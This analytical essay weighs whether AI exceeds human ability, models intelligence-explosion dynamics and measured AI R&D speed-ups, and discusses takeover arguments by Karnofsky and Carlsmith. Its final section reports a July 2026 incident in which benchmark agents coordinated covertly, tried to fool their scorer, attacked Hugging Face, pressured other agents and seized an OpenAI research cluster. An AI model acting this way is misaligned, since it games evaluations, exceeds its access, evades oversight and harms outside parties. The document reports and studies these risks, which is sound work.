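*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In four comparisons between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 9 to 20 points a question. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that the professionals were better. That p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could really have been about six points ahead. Individually, four of the ten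 professionals still finished above every bot.

So the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters has not yet been falsified, though *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, lists it among predictions already falsified or soon to be. But we would expect a tie whether AI has reached a limit it shares with people or is on its way past them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

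The main opposing evidence Alexander considers is a 2010 study co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets had only 3 to 6 per cent less error than simple statistical models of sports results and film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results unpredictable. Even in sports, the market's gain over the simple model was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' records. His reply shows that the gain was more impressive than it looked, but not how much more forecasters could improve.

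Developers can also train an AI to forecast in a way that no person can be trained. They can give it only the information available at some past date, ask it about events that have since happened, and have it learn from its mistakes. The AI gets feedback on its forecasts much faster this way, because nobody has to wait for the events to happen.

It works less well for the questions that governments and companies most need to answer, such as how a cut in police funding would affect crime. The funding is either cut or not, so nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them. In November 2026, experts there thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

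### Laboratory biology

In laboratory work, good advice helps only if someone can carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet, on tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5 per cent of the AI group (four people) and nearly 7 per cent of the internet group (five people) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, though this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

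With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubled completion rate. Combining the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, AI could have made success less likely or much more likely. The trial is also weak evidence about current models because it took place in the summer of 2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

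The study didn't compare AI with expert biologists, so it can't show whether AI has passed people in biology. But it illustrates how skill with text may fail to carry over to physical work. A novice has to notice that a cell culture looks wrong, because the model has only the information the novice provides.

### Where answers are cheap to check

AI has gained most clearly where someone can check an answer quickly. Suppose a system has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on each attempt. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

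1 − 0.999^10,000,

which is more than 99.99 per cent. With a reliable checker, the system can find and keep a correct proof. Without one, it has about ten correct proofs hidden among 10,000 and no way of knowing which they are. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the model.

Chess was an early example of machines passing people, because the rules settle who has won. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for some years afterwards a good player working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the person in such a team can now hardly do better than defer to the computer. *AI is Not Normal Technology* offers this history as a parallel for how Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may age.

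Mathematics has followed much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best system solved about 5 per cent when Epoch released the collection in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. In between, Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but the errors could not plausibly explain such a large increase. Because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, a high score shows that a machine can match specialists across many fields but doesn't show that it can find what none of them could.

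Open problems are a harder test, and early claims that AI had solved them were overstated. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 such problems. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had searched the internet and found other people's overlooked solutions. Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved problem 124 in six hours. A proof checker confirmed that the proof was correct, but a checker can't confirm that a proof answers the question people meant to ask. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, pointed out that there were two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Fields Medalist Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and that without it the result followed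 from a known theorem.

By late 2026 AI's results were much harder to explain away. The Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, and that mathematicians had thousands of pages of its proofs to work through. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

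OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced in September, is less settled. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that many people find it credible, but that it has no formal recognition yet. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents on the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. One of those rivals, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, had been working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and AI tools. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken the same route as the two of them. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies. Even if the proof is correct, it may show only that many agents can finish before two AI-assisted mathematicians taking the same route.

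### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest result so far is Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros keep at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code, having found it with Anthropic's model Claude.

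No person could read that much code, so mathematicians had to rely on software. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is less circular than it sounds, because language models are statistical and can make things up, while Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, only applies fixed logical rules. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version.

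The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem in Mathlib, not an easier version by mistake, as happened with problem 124. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Programmers have formally proved, assuming standard set theory, that two of these checkers cannot accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

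The proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis has been certified since early news reports called it unverified. The certification doesn't cover Alpöge's further claim to have proved a generalised version for a wider family of functions. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to award the prize, since it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. Those rules also require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. James Maynard, another Fields Medal winner, said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

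Claude also did not work entirely alone. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his note that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We don't know whether Claude could have chosen the approach itself. People may also have been closer to a proof than the long wait suggests. On the same day, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof after almost 12 years of work without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, considered the draft credible and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand.

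Even with these reservations, Claude made advances that its expert partner could not fully follow, and together they completed a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic, which built Claude, said in August that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

### How far cheap checking explains the results

Much of the difference between these domains comes from how easy it is to check an answer. A computer can check a proof in hours, while a biologist may wait weeks to learn that a culture has failed, and nobody learns how a rejected policy would have turned out. Forecasting lies in between, and AI got better at it as developers found ways to get feedback without waiting.

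Open-ended research fits the pattern too, because people disagree about what counts as a good result. In a July 2026 study that Heylighen cites, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and the authors may have preferred their own approach, but their judgement would not have mattered if the results only had to pass a proof checker.

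Being able to check an answer quickly isn't always enough to find one, however. Anyone with a coded message and its original text can test a key almost instantly, but a good 128-bit cipher has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and no known method is much faster than trying them one by one. In mathematics, too, nobody could be sure in advance that a machine could find proofs of important theorems with a feasible amount of search, and that may still be impossible for some famous problems.

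Persuasion is an exception in the other direction, because AI leads there even though no checker can determine which argument is right. AI's advantage was writing quickly, which developers could give it without a checker. Other tasks may also reward speed or breadth, so we can't assume people are safe from competition wherever answers are hard to verify.

### From superhuman tasks to superintelligence

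If human ability were a general ceiling, machines could not exceed it at any cognitive task, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea. Chess was already a counterexample, though a sceptic could call it a closed game with little bearing on serious thought. That objection is much harder to make about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who still expects AI to stop at the human level has to make the case for particular tasks and say whether chaos, search, missing data or something else will stop it there.

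Showing that a machine is superintelligent requires much more evidence, because superintelligence has to cover virtually all domains. Many superhuman results in mathematics would not be enough. Mathematicians can work without experiments and can tell when they have succeeded, while a general or a finance minister often can't do either. A machine might prove every theorem that people care about and still be no better than a competent official at judging how a rival government will respond to a threat.

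## What a singularity would require and what it would change

AI research has a special effect on how fast AI improves, because a machine that was good at it could help build machines that are better at everything else.

### The loop

In Good's loop, each AI system builds a successor that is better at AI research. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the loop can fail in several ways. AI may speed up only part of the research, so people still set the pace. A successor may be better at many things but not at AI research. Or each round may bring a smaller improvement than the one before.

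How long a round of improvement takes depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for a better way of training a model, to seconds for a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools). The quickest loops probably have the least room for improvement. An agent could keep rewriting its own scaffold, but it will soon run out of improvements if the model inside stays the same.

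### The growth equation

Most mathematical accounts of the loop start from

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*,

where *A* is the AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it grows, *k* is a constant, and *r* is how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If *r* is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. If *r* is 2, it improves four times as fast. Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year.

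| *r* | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.5 | 6 | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 3.1 | 12 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1.65 | 4.5 | 148 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 16 | Infinite at year 4 | Singularity |
| 2 | 2.00 | Infinite at year 2 | | Singularity |

This equation produces a singularity only if *r* exceeds 1. But after a year, all five systems are still between 1.5 and 2, and measurements of real AI are too rough to tell them apart reliably.

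To estimate *r*, researchers often borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology advances:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and *β* is above 0, because good ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

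If AI does the research, however, the number of researchers depends on the technology. If *A* is how efficiently AI uses computing power, a company with a fixed supply of chips can run twice as many digital researchers each time *A* doubles. This raises *r* to 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 if *λ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, automation would raise *r* from 0.5 to 1.2. Ord calls this a labour explosion, because the model adds researchers without making them cleverer. In Bostrom's terms, it could produce a collective superintelligence without any gain in quality. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

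### Why generation time matters

In the equation, every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time, and his main result is that whether a singularity happens depends on it.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the improvements are. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

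- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- The improvements add up to more than any finite limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by an astronomical number. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the rounds get shorter slightly faster and the total is about 101 years. Capability is infinite by the end of that time, even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*.

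Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If a system improves by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it is about 310 times as capable after a year and about 80 million times as capable after two. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but capability is still finite on every date. Ord thinks this is the kind of growth to expect from a strong loop once we allow for generation time, and that a singularity is much harder to get. Like Hutter, he warns that some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, METR's time horizon would become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the tasks in METR's test, even though that system might still be unable to learn on the job.

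### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple case in 1985. Computer speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose that AI systems take over the research behind this, and that they run on the computers they improve. After each doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and

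2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4.

Speed becomes infinite at year 4. Now suppose each doubling must take at least three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 times (5 doublings) |
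| 5 | | 512 times (9 doublings) |

The two cases are identical until three months before the singularity. After that, the speed of the computers with the three-month minimum grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year.

In Ord's rough picture of a real explosion, capability would first grow exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI took over more of the work, each round of improvement would take less time, and growth would be faster than exponential. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential than the first, and eventually it would level off at some ceiling. A singularity in the strict sense never happens in this picture, but the equations for one may fit quite well for a few years.

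### Diminishing returns

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway self-improvement would follow. He pointed out that AI systems tend to improve quickly at first and then slow down, and that if each gain is half the one before, a system could improve itself forever without passing a fixed level of intelligence.

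The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that diminishing improvements don't always have a finite total. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, although every term is smaller than the one before. He is right about the mathematics, but the sum grows so slowly that a system improving this way would need more than 12,000 generations to become ten times as capable as it was at the start. At three months a generation, that would take about 3,000 years. The series would produce an explosion only if the generations also got shorter fast enough. Yampolskiy adds that a better system might find more valuable improvements, which is possible, but he offers no evidence for it.

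Walsh thought one of his strongest objections was that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. In 2016 he could say that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech without improving their own training method, since people had made all those improvements. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research, though he agrees that Walsh's objection is probably the strongest. His answer doesn't explain how the loop would start, because AI would have to contribute to research well before it was superintelligent.

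Thorstad bases his case against the singularity partly on the history of research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is evidence that *β* in Jones's equation is well above 0, and a good reason to think that human research won't explode. But it is less of a problem for automated research, because a company that can copy its researchers may be able to get 18 times as many. The outcome then depends on whether *λ* exceeds *β*, and estimates of both are uncertain. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since a process can't go faster than its slowest essential step. Copying researchers doesn't remove a bottleneck in factories or experiments.

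### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on this. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic said in September that it had used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work that AI does also differs from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

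Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September.

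METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published a higher estimate on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its overall best guess was a twofold speed-up, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

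Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's range is wide enough to include Anthropic's September estimate, so the two may not disagree by much. But METR had scores for three unreleased models that were better than any public one, and Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is much less clear without them. Outsiders also can't check how METR reached the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning from the public version.

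Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a twofold speed-up unless they exaggerated or something else held the research back. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research would go twice as fast. Even if that 55 per cent took no time at all, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. Progress could go much faster only if AI also sped up the remaining 45 per cent. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

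Evidence from other companies is more limited. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That doesn't contradict METR's finding, which covers only Anthropic.

### How strong the loop has to be

A twofold speed-up could be a single step up, or it could be the start of something that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out which. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stayed the same. In the growth equation, this means that *r* is above 1. In their model it happens when

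(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1.

They put the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch index and estimate the last factor at 6.5. Research effort therefore has to increase by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each point.

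To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that an AI model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. But they expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

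This result is fragile. They list one estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who thinks that algorithms as a whole become ten times as efficient each year. With his figure and the others unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. A lower estimate of 2.5 times a year would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. The 12-fold productivity that staff reported to METR was double what they had reported a few months earlier. If total research effort doubled within five index points, the gain would be at the 15 per cent threshold. Total effort probably rose by less, since it also includes the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

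Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost falls by half, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely. They also think a loop could speed up work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while progress elsewhere remains slow.

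Chan, Winter and their co-authors are more worried. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, and all of them signed in a personal capacity. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who work on the most advanced AI today. They think preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. The Hungarian news site Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that, in some of the models the group cites, progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

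They write that the explosion has not begun but that the newest systems are probably close to the turning point, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). They also list things that could slow it, including shortages of data and computing power and the three months or more it takes to train a large model. If training still took three months when progress was ten times faster, either each new model would have to contain about two and a half years of progress at today's pace, or AI would have to improve without a new model being trained from scratch.

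### What speed would add to questions of power

Growth can matter for power without reaching infinity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve, we would get a decade of progress every year.

People would have less time to respond. A law that takes two years to pass and enforce would arrive after four years' worth of progress at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, and after 20 years' worth at ten times the old pace. Governments could use AI to draft rules and analyse evidence more quickly, but elections, court cases and treaty negotiations would probably still take months or years. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought says it is most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks emerge. An explosion would make progress fastest during that period, and would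 leave less time to deal with every other risk from AI, including unemployment and authoritarian rule.

A fast loop would also widen the gap between the leader and everyone else. In Solomonoff's example, a company with a six-month lead has computers about 1.2 times as fast as its rival's at first. If each doubling of speed takes at least three months, the leader's computers eventually become four times as fast as the rival's, and the ratio stops growing. With no minimum, the leader reaches infinite speed when its rival has completed only three doublings. A limit on how quickly AI can build its successors would therefore also limit the advantage of a head start.

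How much power the leader gains depends on how it can use its advantage. A rival might steal the leader's model or copy its methods, and a company with a much better AI still needs other people's factories and has to obey a government. But Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict. The best systems may also stay inside the company that built them, as Anthropic's three unreleased models did, so rivals and governments might not find out how far behind they were until it was too late to catch up.

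Finally, people would have far fewer chances to learn from systems of intermediate ability. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were capable enough to cause serious trouble but not to escape human control permanently. METR published its investigation about six weeks later. At ten times the pace, AI would have made more than a year's worth of progress by then, and the findings would have described systems that developers had already replaced. Larger jumps between models could also skip the systems capable enough to reveal a dangerous flaw but too weak to exploit it. Ord adds that if AI systems design their successors, a single system with goals its makers didn't intend could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

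## Whether human-level AI in large numbers could take power

An intelligence explosion would make AI harder to control, but people could lose control without one. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people could defeat all of humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, used "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He considered only whether they could succeed, not whether they would ever try.

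### Karnofsky's argument

He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the company that trained the first one could use the same hardware to run a huge number of copies. The copies could do well-paid work, such as writing software or trading shares, and the money could buy hardware to run more copies. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Before long, the AI population might rival the human one in size and wealth.

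Karnofsky compares large numbers of human-level AIs with a planet of highly skilled people, about as numerous as we are, who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would have good reason to worry about them, even though they had no bodies here and were no cleverer than us.

People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects companies to have spread them throughout the economy by then, perhaps even to robots and weapons, because it is profitable. In the meantime, the systems could behave well, much as rebels mostly hold off attacking until they have a real chance of winning. They could also recruit people through persuasion, payment or threats.

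Keeping the number of copies small might not be safe either. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers, most of the others could still run it, and one escaped system could copy itself onto them. Karnofsky describes this using the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

He says little about speed of thought, and his argument doesn't require thinking of higher quality than ours. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies coordinate against people. His conclusion depends on that assumption, so it doesn't apply to a million human-level systems that compete with each other or simply do their jobs as a very large workforce.

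### How many copies

If training takes *C* operations over *t* seconds, and one human-equivalent worker needs *w* operations a second, the training hardware can run

*C*/(*t* × *w*) workers at once.

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Its hardware therefore performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The number of AI workers it could run depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, for which Carlsmith's best guess was 10¹⁵ operations a second.

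| Operations a second per worker | Workers running at once | Equivalent in people working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.8 million | 24 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 58,000 | 240,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 580 | 2,400 |

The last column is higher because machines can work all 168 hours of the week. If its chips could pass data quickly enough, the company could also run fewer workers at a higher speed, for example 580 at a hundred times human speed instead of 58,000 at human speed.

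On the middle estimate, the company gets the equivalent of a large corporation's staff, far too few to rival humanity. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies running for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. With 5 × 10²⁶ and 10¹⁵ instead, his method gives about 16,000 copies for a year. Most of the difference comes from his assumption that the training run would be 2,000 times as large. This means that the more computation it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies its makers can run once they succeed.

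Running 250 million workers at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would take about 4,300 times as much hardware as in the example. If computing power quadrupled every year, it would grow that much in about six years. This would be fast but ordinary exponential growth, with no singularity. Electricity might be a bigger obstacle. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so 250 million of them would draw 175 gigawatts, more than a third of what the United States uses on average. At 10¹³ operations a second per worker, the same workforce would need only 1.75 gigawatts, about the output of two nuclear reactors.

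Current language models are closer to the low end of the range for computation. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model does roughly two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number it uses to process that token). With 100 billion active parameters and 50 tokens a second, that comes to 10¹³ operations a second. This measures only the computation needed to produce text at that speed, not whether the text is as useful as a competent person's work.

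We need the same caution with counts of agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents running at once, but that number isn't directly comparable to the 58,000 workers in the table. An agent is one running copy of a model with a task and some tools. It may spend much of its time waiting for a program to finish or for a person to answer. An engineer might start ten agents on the same problem and use only one result. Some agents write code much faster than any person but get stuck on problems a new employee could solve in a morning. So 30,000 agents could do the work of far fewer than 30,000 people, or on some tasks far more.

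### Carlsmith's conditions

Large numbers alone wouldn't make AI systems turn against people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith set out what else would have to happen. He considered systems that are superhuman at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to recognise how more power would help those plans. These systems need not be superintelligent. He estimated how likely each of six conditions was to hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did.

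| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
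| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Someone who now regards the first two conditions as certain and keeps his estimates for the rest gets about 10 per cent.

A singularity is not one of Carlsmith's six conditions. A sudden intelligence explosion would make the fifth more likely, but a gradual loss of control would also satisfy it. The third and fourth rest on the idea that money, computers and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system could seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about Carlsmith's overall estimate comes from it.

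### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face gave researchers unusually detailed evidence about coordination. OpenAI's agents were each supposed to work alone on ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

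Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a way to work out the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

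The agents divided the work, with some looking for passwords, others looking for security flaws, and others handling communication. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents back to it. The agents used messages such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. Some ran experiments because the results might help the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take part.

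The agents also got in each other's way. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another had blocked its work and ignored requests to pause. Some agents refused to join because they judged the attack unethical, and a few took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent reasoned that it should not attack an outside company, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents this easy to persuade can form a group quickly, but an opponent who could post messages might persuade them to change course just as easily.

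No person stopped the attack at its height. Early on July 12 many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the investigators don't know why. By then the attack had found little to help fool the scorer. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on July 13. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the test runs. In late May one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board, but the people in charge of responding to a security incident on July 5 did not know the board existed.

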